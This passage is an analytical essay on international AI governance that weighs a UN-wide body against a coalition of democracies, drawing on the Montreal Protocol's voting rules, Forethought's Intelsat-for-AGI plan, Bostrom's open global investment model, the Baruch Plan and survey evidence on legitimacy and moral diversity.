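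Bargaining among 193 governments took only part of the 21 months. Six months passed between the Compact and the first draft of the resolution. Members then agreed on the text in about five months, as long as the G7 needed for its code. Appointing the panel took almost six more months, and governments then waited another five for a meeting timed to coincide with an existing conference. A UN body with permanent staff and a standing panel could therefore work much faster with the same members. The G7 comparison somewhat favors the UN, because the G7 negotiated detailed advice for developers while the UN mostly settled who would meet and when.

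### Why the texts were weak

The number of member states does not explain why the UN's new bodies have no power to regulate AI. The Compact had called for a panel and a dialogue, and CADE's *Elements Paper for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* shows that the Dialogue's outputs were already expected to be non-binding before the resolution was first drafted. Governments did not bargain away a strong regulator. Costa Rica and Spain may have aimed low because they expected the United States or others to refuse anything stronger, much as sponsors in the Security Council drop a draft when they expect a veto. The published drafts do not record who asked for what, so they cannot show whether this happened.

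The February 2026 vote is better evidence because the United States opposed the panel and lost, so one powerful government could not block the decision in a body that votes by majority. But the Assembly can only make recommendations, so a vote for compulsory model testing by the same margin would not have bound American developers.

Including every country did cause some problems. Countries disagreed over human rights and over whether help or safety should come first, and these disagreements affected what the UN discussed and who could take part. A group of rich democracies would probably have had fewer of them. But a smaller group would still have faced the American objection to regulation, and the groups that included the United States did not overcome it. The G7 wrote a voluntary code, and the Council of Europe let governments choose how to treat companies.

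This doesn't prove that a coalition of democracies would fail. The G7 never tried to write binding rules for frontier AI, and an American government that wanted such rules could probably get them through a small group sooner than through the UN. A direct comparison isn't possible because no one has yet put the same strong proposal to both a small group and all states. The proposal that 21 countries made in September 2026 is the closest thing to a test of the UN, but it started without the United States or China.

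## Can voting rules and limited powers prevent deadlock without excluding anyone?

A body can include every country without giving each one a veto. Its founders can let a large majority decide, excuse objectors from new rules, hand urgent matters to a small committee, or agree to renegotiate after some years. Each of these makes deadlock less likely but requires some government to give something up.

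### The Montreal Protocol's last-resort vote

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and nearly every country has joined it. Members can add a new chemical by amending the treaty with a two-thirds vote, but the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They can tighten the limits on a chemical already covered by passing an adjustment, which binds every member six months after formal notice, even those that voted against it.

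Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol bind every member. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that this is unusual, since most environmental treaties either let objectors opt out or wait for governments to ratify changes. Ratification can take years. By September 1999, only 99 of the protocol's 170 members had ratified its 1992 amendment, and only 24 had ratified its 1997 amendment.

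Members have to seek consensus on an adjustment first. The treaty text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry, allows a two-thirds vote only "as a last resort". Originally, the countries in favour also had to account for at least half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. The Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) replaced this condition with a requirement for majorities of both the developing and the developed countries that vote.

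Suppose 190 members vote, 140 of them developing countries and 50 developed. An adjustment needs a two-thirds majority, which is 127 votes. The developing countries could reach that by themselves, but they also need the support of 26 developed countries. Even if all the developed countries agree, they need at least 77 developing ones. Blocking an adjustment takes 25 developed countries or any 64 countries, so no single country can veto one.

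Members have used adjustments for some of their largest cuts. The protocol originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, by 1999. Adjustments changed this to a complete phase-out by 1996. In 2007, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, members sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, which had replaced many CFCs. The ozone layer is healing and should recover by around mid-century, according to a United Nations handbook (2018).

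Members of the Montreal Protocol hardly ever vote. According to the environmental news site Grist, they held no votes until 2016. Melissa Blue Sky, a lawyer at the Center for International Environmental Law, told Grist that consensus works only because there is "a threat of a vote". Her explanation is plausible and matches what Kemp expects of the climate talks, but the protocol is weak evidence for it because its members had other reasons to agree.

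DeSombre describes several of these reasons. American companies already faced limits at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face them too. Some of the main producers of the harmful chemicals also invented the substitutes, so a ban gave them a new market. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and a fund to cover their agreed additional costs. Members also had to stop trading in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, which made it expensive to leave after losing a vote.

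A last-resort vote also doesn't protect the majority from pressure. In 2025 more than 60 members of the International Maritime Organization voted to approve a target for cutting emissions from shipping, and 16 voted against. After the Trump administration intervened, members postponed the vote on adoption of the rules by a year, Grist reports.

An AI treaty could use adjustments to keep its rules current. The founding text might require tests for models above some amount of computing power, and later votes could change the amount or the tests. But the choice of groups for a double majority would affect who could block a change. If one group contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. With ten AI-producing countries in the group, six would be enough. The protocol's original condition would be worse here. If countries in favour had to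 hold half of the world's AI computing power, the United States could block any adjustment alone, since it has most of that power.

### Letting objectors opt out

An opt-out lets a majority adopt a rule without imposing it on countries that object. Governments accept majority voting much more readily when they can opt out. *Treaty amendment procedures* (Bélanger and Morin, 2023) classified 491 procedures for changing environmental treaties. In 266 of them, any member can stop a change from being adopted or taking effect. In another 193, a majority can adopt a change, but objectors can stay out of it.

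Only 30 procedures are stricter. In 14 of these, a country that does not accept the change has to leave the treaty. Under the International Tropical Timber Agreement, for example, members have 90 days to ratify a change once enough others have done so. In the other 16, a majority can bind a country that objects but remains a member. The remaining two procedures were too unclear to classify.

Opt-outs leave members with different obligations. The Stockholm Convention, which restricts long-lasting poisons such as certain pesticides, began with 12 substances, and its members later added more. At the time of Bélanger and Morin's study, Australia had accepted none of 20 additions, India eight and China 11. A treaty can make opting out harder by counting silence as consent, so that a government has to object openly before a deadline.

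Opt-outs would do little harm to an AI accident-reporting scheme, because each report is useful even if some countries send none. They would do far more harm to a required safety test, because the country most likely to opt out is the one whose developers would have to take it. The rule could pass easily and still not cover the models it was written for.

### Giving urgent decisions to a small executive

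An emergency may need a decision within hours, so members would have to authorise an executive in advance to make it. In *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI*, Bostrom compares the problem to a military campaign, which depends on commanders who can use their own judgment as circumstances change.

The Montreal Protocol offers a modest precedent. An Executive Committee of 14 governments runs the fund that helps developing countries comply. At its third meeting, the committee rejected every work programme proposed by the agencies that carry out its projects, because the programmes were confusing and overlapped. It later let its staff send weak proposals back before it met. So a small committee can make firm decisions under a nearly universal treaty. But this committee was deciding on grants, and the agencies could submit better plans later. An executive committee for AI might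 not be able to correct its mistake if it waited too long or shut down the wrong data centre.

Suppose the treaty let a nine-member executive order a developer to pause for 30 days, after which the full membership would vote. If extending the pause required a majority, a deadlocked vote would let the developer resume, whereas if lifting it required a majority, the pause would continue. Governments with large AI companies would presumably insist on the first rule.

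Delegation makes capture easier and the choice of officials more important. Bostrom warns that the faster AI develops, the more will depend on the values and competence of whoever holds the key positions.

Bostrom also suggests a way for countries to share the power to stop a project without holding a meeting. Each country would have a cryptographic key and would regularly send a signed message to the project's data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. If nine countries had keys and the data centres needed four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to halt the project. If the data centres needed all nine, every country would have a veto. Bostrom proposes this to protect foreign investors from an American takeover, but countries could also use it to stop the project in an emergency. However, whoever controls a data centre might find a way to disable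 the mechanism.

### Agreeing to renegotiate later

A government that would never accept a poor share of the votes permanently may accept one for ten years. Intelsat's members started quickly on such temporary terms, and the United States gave up its majority when they renegotiated.

The treaty has to settle what happens if the new talks fail. If the interim rules continue, as Intelsat's did, the countries that benefit from them can stall. If the rules lapse, countries that would prefer no rules can stall, much as China ended the UN mission in North Macedonia in 1999 by vetoing its renewal. The early decisions, such as which values engineers give the first AGI systems, may matter most.

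### The plan for an Intelsat for AGI

In a January 2026 note, Forethought combined several of these remedies in a proposal for an international project to build AGI. Forethought admits that the specifics are almost certainly wrong, but few other proposals are detailed enough to show who would control what.

The project would have nine founding members. Five are the English-speaking countries that already share intelligence: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the supply of chips. Taiwan is important too, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it more likely that China will join. China, Taiwan, other countries and large companies could buy shares as non-founding members.

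The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise manage. Member countries would ban large training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. Non-members that stopped training frontier models would count as "in good standing" and get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, some of its equity, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

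Votes would be proportional to equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founders would hold a combined 15%. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, half split equally and half by population. Non-founders could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

A simple majority would settle most questions. Major questions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major questions include which company builds AGI, what limits to place on its values, when to deploy or release a model, whom to exclude from membership, and how to amend the treaty.

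### Who could pass or block a decision

The table assumes that countries hold all the shares and that every share carries a vote.

| Decision | Needed to pass | Who can pass it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most matters | More than 50% of votes | The United States alone | The United States alone |
| Major matters | Two thirds of votes and six of nine founders | All nine founders, or the United States with at least five other founders and enough further votes | The United States alone, or any four founders |

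On ordinary matters the United States could outvote everyone else combined, so its vote alone would decide them and there would be no deadlock.

On major matters, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just above two thirds, so they could choose AGI's values without any other country's vote. The non-founders together would have 33%, just short of the share needed to block a decision. Four founders could block one with far fewer votes. If the eight smaller founders held equal shares, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would have 7.5% between them, but they could stop the United States from deploying a model.

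Shares owned by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the United States would hold 67.5% of that, which is more than two thirds. It would still need the support of five other founders under Forethought's main proposal, but the draft treaty in the appendix leaves out that condition, so the United States could then make every decision alone. The same could be true at the start, before anyone had bought the 23%, unless unsold shares counted towards the total. A cap on any one country's share of the votes would solve this.

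The effect of deadlock would depend on what members were deciding. If they could not agree to deploy a model, they would not deploy it, so disagreement would favour caution. But a member that broke the rules would go unpunished if members could not agree to punish it. Forethought wants permanent terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, but does not say what would happen if members missed the deadline. Since the United States could block any amendment, it could keep its 52% share for as long as the interim terms lasted.

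Forethought recognises that the United States might ignore the votes and seize the project, so it would put half of the data centres in other founding countries and give the leaders of every founder access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted models, and six founders would have to act together to unlock them. Unlike Bostrom's system of keys, kill switches that one founder could use alone would give every founder a veto over whether the project ran, whatever the treaty required for other decisions.

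### What the small founding group costs

The nine founding countries are home to about 9% of the world's people, and none is in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or the Middle East. Forethought calls the arrangement "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from deciding everything.

The free shares would do little to change this. If every country were in good standing, one with ten million people would get about 0.03% of the equity. India would get about 0.9%, but a seat on the project's board requires more than 1% of the investment. A large country could invest enough to get a seat, but most poor ones could not. They would have no real part in making the ban on training frontier models, yet would lose their AI-related trade if they broke it.

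The plan avoids most deadlock by leaving most countries out of the decisions, as critics of inclusive governance recommend. As compensation, those countries would gain, compared with a purely American project, some money, access to AI and a promise about their sovereignty.

### Spreading ownership instead of votes

In Bostrom's open global investment model, private companies develop AGI and investors worldwide can buy their shares. Governments would not run a project together, so they could not deadlock over running one. The government of the country where the companies are based, probably the United States, would set their rules, and a cap might prevent any single country from holding more than 20% of the shares. Bostrom argues that this could start at once because it is close to how AI companies already work, whereas a treaty could take years.

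Owning shares would not necessarily bring much control. In Bostrom's illustration, there are three classes of shares, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each. Anyone could buy the one-vote shares. The other two classes might be only for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some of the 1,000-vote shares going to the founders. If 1% of a company's shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, the owners of that 1% would have 91% of the votes.

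The host government would also keep the power to block a product or stop development. Shares in Anthropic, for example, would not have given European users a vote on the American decision that cut off their access to two of the company's models in June 2026. Other governments could regulate AI within their borders, put diplomatic pressure on Washington or, as a last resort, seize data centres on their territory.

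Bostrom mainly wants investors to have a peaceful stake in the outcome. A Chinese official whose country owned part of an American company might be less desperate to beat or sabotage it. But Bostrom expects rivals to continue their own projects for now. He also grants that other countries might prefer an Intelsat for AGI, because it would look more legitimate and the United States would not tax their share of the profits.

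Open global investment gives up equal representation almost entirely, because who has a say depends on money. Governments can still deadlock over the safety rules that companies in different countries need to share.

### The Baruch Plan

Most of these remedies require a country to accept that others may overrule it, and a country with a veto can refuse. The United States faced this problem in June 1946, when its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan for atomic energy to a UN commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage the most dangerous atomic activities, from mining uranium to producing material for bombs, and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect itself from punishment for breaking the agreement. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

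The Soviet Union rejected the plan. It wanted states to ban and destroy atomic weapons first, and it insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

The veto was only one obstacle, and Soviet leaders might have rejected Baruch's plan even if it had kept the veto. The Americans would have kept their bombs during the transition while the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspectors and gave up its own programme. Soviet leaders also had good reason to expect to lose votes in the UN, where most members leaned towards the West.

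China would be in a similar position under Forethought's plan. It would have to stop training frontier models outside the project, while the United States held a majority of the votes. Even if China bought all 23% on offer, its free shares would bring its total to about 24%, too little to block anything.

### Which remedies still need states to give up a veto?

Opt-outs largely avoid the problem, since no country has to accept a new rule it dislikes. Open global investment also avoids it as far as votes are concerned, but the United States would have to promise credibly never to nationalise a successful AGI company or force foreign investors to sell, and that promise would be hardest to keep when the company mattered most.

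A last-resort vote moves the problem to the founding negotiations, because countries must agree in advance that others may outvote them. Countries that join the Montreal Protocol accept this for adjustments, but negotiators of later treaties have found it harder to arrange. Members of the mercury treaty could not agree on voting, so they decide everything by consensus, according to SPREP's *Minamata Convention on Mercury*. Dawn's *Could voting break the plastics treaty deadlock?* recounts that negotiators of a plastics treaty never applied the voting rule either.

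It is harder still to take a veto away from states that already have it. In *To reform climate COPs, we should start with the voting rules*, Depledge suggests that the climate talks require a seven-eighths majority, or majorities of both developed and developing countries. If all 198 members voted, a seven-eighths majority would be 174, so blocking a decision would take 25 countries instead of one. She still expects the countries that benefit from consensus to fight the change "tooth and nail". In *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, Petri and Karlas (2025) consider majority voting highly unlikely because of the need for consensus.

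If countries delegate decisions to an executive, they will argue instead about what it may do and who sits on it. A temporary arrangement makes the first agreement easier but postpones the dispute over control until the renegotiation, when the leading country may be stronger. Forethought's plan avoids most of this problem for the United States by letting it block any decision. The United States would still give up some freedom, because today it does not need five allies to approve the release of an American model.

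Powerful countries seem reluctant to make this kind of trade. Bélanger and Morin found that treaties whose members differ greatly in economic size are less likely to contain rules for amending them. When such treaties do have amendment rules, the rules tend to give each member more control. This is only a correlation, but it fits the idea that a dominant country would rather bargain again later than risk losing a vote.

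Such a country might accept the risk if staying outside would hurt it more. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans had this effect, and the United States and its allies could try something similar with China by withholding chips. Few countries could do the same to the United States. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea probably could if they acted together, because American AI companies depend on a supply chain that runs through them. Forethought suggests that they threaten to withhold their equipment. It argues that the threat need not be very credible, because the plan asks little of the United States, only that they be able to block a few major decisions. If they wanted more than that, they would have to be more willing to carry out the threat.

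## What does inclusion preserve, and when is it worth the delay?

Every way of preventing deadlock requires some government to give up a power it would rather keep, and a body of all countries would take longer to set up than a small one. Including every country is worth these drawbacks only if it achieves something a coalition of democracies could not. Supporters of inclusion claim that people more readily obey decisions they had a part in, and that powerful countries have less reason to race or fight once they are members. They also claim that more moral views would shape the result, and that nobody could make an irreversible choice for everyone else.

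### Who has a right to a say?

In *Could global democracy satisfy diverse policy values?*, Hale and Koenig-Archibugi (2019) sort the philosophical arguments for global democracy into two kinds. The intrinsic argument is that people are entitled to take part on equal terms in important decisions that affect their lives. The instrumental argument is that people with a vote can better protect their basic interests, such as safety and livelihood.

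Philosophers disagree about how far the entitlement reaches. Some limit it to people bound by a rule, especially one enforced by coercion. Others extend it to anyone whose interests a decision significantly affects. If a coalition only set safety rules for its own companies, foreigners would have a claim under the wider view but probably not under the narrower one. If it also forced other countries to stop training frontier models, people there would have a claim under both. Koenig-Archibugi (2020), in *Who Are the People?*, notes that theorists have offered a wide range of answers to who should rule. But it is hard to see how any democratic answer could let an AGI project that had become a world government ignore most of the people it governed.

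The wider view matters most to poorer countries. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues expect companies in the Global North to build most advanced AI. They expect its effects to fall disproportionately on Global South countries with existing weaknesses, such as fragile state institutions.

Some philosophers reject global democracy. David Miller thinks citizens need some agreement on ethics before they can see a collective decision as their own, and that this agreement is weaker between nations than within them. Robert Jackson values national sovereignty because it lets people live in their own way without foreign interference. These are good reasons to leave most questions to national governments. They also count against a coalition of democracies that comes to govern everyone else, since most of the world would live under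 foreign decisions it had no vote on.

Giving every government a seat also doesn't guarantee every person a say. Hale and Koenig-Archibugi's definition of global democracy requires representatives who answer to citizens, equal representation of the world's people alongside some balance between territories, and independent courts. A UN body in which every country had one vote would satisfy the intrinsic argument only partly, because it would give Tuvalu as much weight as India and many of its delegates would answer to unelected governments.

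### Do people accept a body more readily if it represents them?

Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2017 and 2021. They randomly assigned each person one description of a world government and asked how much they supported it. One description gave no details. In another, people worldwide would be represented through free and fair elections or other kinds of participation. In a third, the government would deal only with global issues such as climate change and peace. A fourth included both the representation and the limit to global issues.

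| World government described as | Support, each country counted equally | Support, countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

People were randomly assigned a description to read, so the promise of representation almost certainly caused the rise in approval from 48% to 67%. Limiting the government's powers had nearly the same effect, and doing both added little more. An AI agency with a narrow task might therefore gain much of this approval without giving everyone a vote.

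Support was generally higher in poorer, less free and less powerful countries. The combined version had about 71% support in China and 56% in Russia, but 55% of Americans opposed it. Other surveys have found American majorities for a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global problems, so the words "world government" may have put people off.

The experiment measured whether people approved of an idea, not whether they would obey a decision. In the equally weighted results, 28 of the 69 percentage points of support for the combined version came from people who only "somewhat" supported it. Ghassim and Pauli did not ask whether respondents would accept a ruling that cost them money, or whether they would like a coalition of democracies as much.

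Governments also have to comply, and representation alone does not ensure that they will, because they respond to more than a sense of fair treatment. The Montreal Protocol used funding and trade penalties to encourage its members to comply. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) treats representation as a condition of fair and credible AI governance, but it also calls for continuous assessments of how well each country participates. These would affect countries' reputations in order to discourage them from withdrawing.

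*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that AI rules have to apply everywhere to work, because bad actors can move or hide their location. This is perhaps its strongest argument for involving more countries. It supports wide coverage, and a government is presumably more willing to enforce a rule it helped to write. But governments also sign treaties that others wrote when the terms are good enough, as most of Intelsat's later members did.

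### Would including rivals prevent a race or a war?

A government that expects a foreign AI project to dominate it has reason to take drastic action. Forethought mentions stealing the project's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), cutting corners on safety to catch up, and military strikes. In its comparison of possible projects, Forethought concedes that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict. It does not estimate how likely that is, or how much including China would reduce the danger.

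Inclusion reassures a rival largely by giving it the power to block decisions. Membership without that power probably reassures it very little. The Soviet Union sat on the UN commission that debated the Baruch Plan and still built its own bomb, partly because it expected to lose the votes. China would have the same worry with one vote among 193 in an AI body that decided by majority. A veto would reassure China much more, but would also bring back the risk of deadlock.

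This benefit also depends on including a few particular countries. Leaving out a country that cannot build frontier AI or attack a data centre may be unjust, but it does not start a race. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) follows this logic in proposing an executive council that would initially consist of the United States and China alone. The council could take new action only by consensus, so each country could stop the other from using it against them. If the two cooperated, they would remove much of the danger of a race, even though the other 191 UN members would at first have no vote on the council.

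### What would a wider range of moral views add?

Whoever controls the first AGI systems may have mistaken ideas about what makes a future good. Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* favors having many moral views represented, mainly because at least some of the people in charge are then likely to be thoughtful, but also because they can compromise with each other. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that humanity is most likely to reach a very good future if people partly agree on ethics and bargain over the rest.

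Such bargains can give a minority most of what it wants while everyone else gives up little. For example, most people may care a lot about Earth and its surroundings and hardly at all about distant galaxies, so they could let a minority with strong views about those galaxies get most of what it wants there.

But a group needs something to bargain with. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* points out that the stronger side in a compromise gets more of what it wants. A country without a vote, an army or any part of the chip supply chain would depend on the goodwill of those who have them. If AGI made its workers unnecessary too, the country would have even less to offer, which is a reason to give it a vote before AGI arrives.

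Governments may also have to commit to less if they want to include more views. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts Western-led bodies, which tie AI governance to human rights and democracy, with Chinese-led ones, which emphasise openness, sovereignty and development. The Chinese-led bodies accept having few shared values in order to attract as many countries as possible. A universal body might therefore hear from more moral traditions but agree on fewer protections for individuals.

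### Decisions that nobody can take back

People can usually bear to lose a vote because they may win the next one. The philosopher Thomas Christiano worries about persistent minorities, groups that lose on almost every issue. He thinks these repeated losses undermine a democracy even if the majority respects everyone's basic rights, because the losers can see that their interests don't count and the majority has no need to listen to them.

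A single vote can leave a group permanently on the losing side if the choice is irreversible. Majority rule is usually defended on the grounds that today's losers may win tomorrow. That defence would not apply if a coalition divided up the resources of space, or gave AI systems values that no one could later change, because the people it left out could not undo the result in a later election.

Inclusion protects countries from having an irreversible choice imposed on them only if the body they belong to can stop it. If delegates are still talking when an AI company settles the matter by default, their seats give them no say in it. A global majority could also impose an irreversible choice on a minority, so a body of all countries would need to require a high qualified majority for such decisions. A coalition could also give outsiders some protection by refusing to make permanent decisions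 until they had joined.

### Forethought's case for a coalition of democracies

Forethought bases its case on the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government. It does not claim that a coalition would be best all things considered. Its least controversial argument is that global democracy would require the United States to give up a lot of power, so campaigning for it might make any shared project less likely and leave the United States to go ahead alone.

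Forethought also expects a coalition to be harder to turn into a dictatorship than a project involving only one government. It supposes that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting autocratic power. If a takeover needed four such leaders to cooperate, the chance that all four wanted it would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

This figure assumes that the leaders are independent of each other, but political moods often cross borders. Suppose that one time in ten, a shared rise in authoritarian feeling increases every leader's chance to 80%, and that otherwise it is about 13%. Each leader's overall chance is still 20%, but the chance that all four want autocratic power is about 4%, roughly 26 times higher than if they were independent. In Forethought's plan, the United States could also decide ordinary matters alone. The protection would come from the few major decisions that need six founders,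 and from the kill switches.

The more controversial part of the case is that including the rest of the world would add little. Going from one ruler to a hundred million people represented multiplies the number by 100 million, while going on to eight billion multiplies it by only 80. Forethought adds that most beings who matter morally would have no vote either way, because they are future people, animals or digital minds. It also fears that a global electorate would be friendlier to authoritarian rule.

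### Does value follow the logarithm of headcount?

Counting orders of magnitude means assuming that each tenfold increase in the number of people represented adds the same value. The table shows this calculation for Forethought's plan, whose nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's people, and then the same calculation for governments.

| Step | Orders of magnitude, counting people | Orders of magnitude, counting governments |
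|---|---|---|
| From one ruler to a democratic United States acting alone | 8.5 | 0 |
| From the United States to the nine founders | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| From the nine founders to all 193 UN members | 1.0 | 1.3 |

If we count people, almost all the value comes from the United States being a democracy. Adding its eight partners is then worth about a third as much as adding the rest of the world. Forethought wants those partners mainly because they could stop an American leader from seizing control, which a headcount does not measure. China or India might also provide that check, though including China would bring an authoritarian government into the project.

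If we count governments, the last step is the largest. This measure is also crude, because it treats a dictatorship and a democracy alike. But governments would appoint the project's board, and nine officials from allied countries may hold a much narrower range of views than the hundreds of millions of people they represent.

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* examines the logarithm directly. One of its models includes a few people who would use great power to do as much good as possible, and a few rivals whose goals require the same resources. Everyone else cares little about how people use distant parts of space. In this model, the value of the future is the share of those resources that goes to the first group.

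Suppose one person in 10,000 belongs to the first group and one in 10,000 belongs to a rival group. A random selection of 100 powerholders probably includes nobody from either group, and the expected value is 1% of the maximum. The expected value rises to 43% with 10,000 powerholders and 50% with a million. Adding more powerholders after that barely raises it, because the two groups already divide the resources in proportion to their numbers.

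Nobody knows how rare such benefactors are. Forethought's guesses range from one person in four to one in a million. Given that much uncertainty, each tenfold increase in the number of powerholders brings a similar gain, until there are about a million of them.

A second model concerns goods that everyone values a little, though less than their own private goals. If each person values spending on the shared good a thousandth as much as spending on a private goal, at least a thousand people must agree to contribute before the deal benefits them all. Forethought again estimates that the gains level off at around a million people. Having more powerholders also adds some danger, since one of them might want to destroy a great deal. From this narrow perspective, Forethought puts the best number of powerholders at between 10,000 and a million.

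A million people is about 0.01% of humanity, so on these models a coalition representing hundreds of millions would already have all the moral diversity it could benefit from. That supports Forethought's conclusion more strongly than the logarithm does. But the models assume that powerholders differ as much as randomly chosen people, and Forethought acknowledges that small groups who take power are likely to be much more alike. Forethought also leaves out fairness and legitimacy, and guesses that the best number of powerholders overall is higher than its models suggest.

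The logarithm is even less suited to the claim that everyone is entitled to a say. If each person has an equal claim, a project run by nine countries wrongs the other 91% of humanity, however well it reflects their opinions. Those claims still hold even though future people cannot take part, and a permanent mistake is worse because far more people would have to live with it.

### Are moral views spread evenly across countries?

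A coalition could represent people outside it quite well if most disagreements ran within countries rather than between them. Hale and Koenig-Archibugi tested whether they do by comparing the spread of opinions on public policy within each country with the spread across the world. They used two surveys of around 50,000 people each, which together covered 72 countries and 86% of the world's population.

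Opinion across the world was only slightly more varied and polarised than opinion within the average country. Divisions overlapped slightly less, so people who disagreed on one issue were a little more likely to agree on another. A typical person was no further from the world's middle opinion than from the middle opinion in an average country. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected to a world parliament because citizens of small countries would not accept being continually outvoted by more than a billion Chinese and a billion Indians. These results suggest people would often not vote along national lines.

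Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, also found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. They used three sets of surveys, the largest of which covered about 85,000 people in 62 countries. People everywhere attached great importance to autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity values looked like a good marker of national culture.

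This evidence can be used to argue for or against inclusion. If opinions vary little between countries, a coalition loses less by leaving most of them out, but it also risks less by including them.

But averages can hide large differences on particular questions. Since the 1980s, views in rich Western countries on divorce, homosexuality and obedience in children have diverged from those in much of the world. If AGI's specification had to cover how it should treat such subjects, a group of rich democracies would be a poor sample of humanity.

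People who share values can also want different things because their circumstances differ. Someone in Nairobi and someone in Toronto may both think a government should look after its own citizens first. If Canada alone had a vote on how to divide the profits from AGI, the two would then disagree about the division. Surveys of values don't capture this conflict, and it may be the one that matters most when countries share out wealth.

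### Would a global electorate be more authoritarian?

Forethought cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of rule by the military or a strong leader. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join the coalition: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

The 64% figure does not appear in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which reports the survey. Pew gives a median of 31% across all 24 countries, the same number that Forethought gives for the likely members alone. The 64% is probably an average weighted by population. If so, leaving out India would reduce it to around 50%, because India had the highest support, at 85%, and contains about two fifths of the people in the surveyed countries.

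The relevant number therefore depends on the voting rule. If each person had a vote, India would count heavily and Forethought's comparison would be fair. If each country had one vote, the better comparison would be with the typical country in the survey, which looks much like the likely members. Neither number includes China or Russia, because Pew did not ask these questions there.

Support for a strong leader at home may also be a poor guide to how people would vote on a world body. Respondents counted as supporters if they approved of either strong-leader or military rule, and they could also approve of democracy. When Pew Research Center asked people what would improve democracy in their country, hardly anyone proposed replacing it.

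In Ghassim and Pauli's experiment, at least 75% of respondents in India, Indonesia and Kenya supported a democratic world government limited to global issues. Yet according to Counterpoint's report of Pew's results, 77% of respondents in Indonesia and 67% in Kenya supported authoritarian rule. Many people in Indonesia and Kenya seem to support both ideas. But Ghassim and Pauli surveyed people online, so their samples probably contained more city dwellers and graduates than Pew's.

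Authoritarian influence is still a danger, but it comes mainly from governments. In a body of states, the Chinese government would cast China's vote, whatever its citizens said in a survey. The bloc's vote against a press-freedom group's application at the UN is better evidence of that danger than the survey is.

### A break-even comparison

Suppose governments can try to create either an inclusive body or a coalition, and either attempt may fail, leaving a fallback worth R. The inclusive body succeeds with probability q and is then worth V. The coalition succeeds with probability s and is then worth W.

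Trying for the inclusive body has an expected value of R + q(V − R), and trying for the coalition has an expected value of R + s(W − R). Inclusion is better if q(V − R) is greater than s(W − R). The numbers below are illustrative, with s set at 0.8 throughout.

| Situation | Fallback (R) | Coalition succeeds (W) | Inclusive body succeeds (V) | q must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion adds a lot | 20 | 70 | 100 | 0.50 |
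| Inclusion adds little | 20 | 70 | 75 | 0.73 |
| The fallback is tolerable | 50 | 70 | 100 | 0.32 |
| Excluded powers retaliate against the coalition | 20 | 50 | 100 | 0.30 |

A critic and a supporter of inclusive governance could agree on every probability and still disagree about V. On the logarithmic view, a coalition representing a hundred million people has about 81% of the value of including everyone. If W is 70, V is then about 87, and q must exceed 0.60. Someone who cares more about equal claims or the danger of war would see a larger gap between V and W.

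Delay raises the required chance of success. If the inclusive negotiations take longer, and the extra time brings a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves nothing of value, q in the first situation would have to exceed 0.58 instead of 0.50. With a 25% chance of disaster, q would have to exceed 0.75. Above 40%, the coalition would be better even if the inclusive talks were certain to succeed.

The comparison also assumes that the choice is final, which it may not be. If governments could still form the coalition after the inclusive talks failed, they would lose only time, and the fallback would be worth 60, the expected value of trying for the coalition. Even with a 10% chance of disaster during the delay, q would then need to exceed only about 0.17. But Forethought's worry about feasibility would raise the threshold. If failed talks made the United States give up on partners altogether, the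 fallback might fall from 20 to 10, and q would have to exceed 0.56 even without any danger from delay.

### Safety rules

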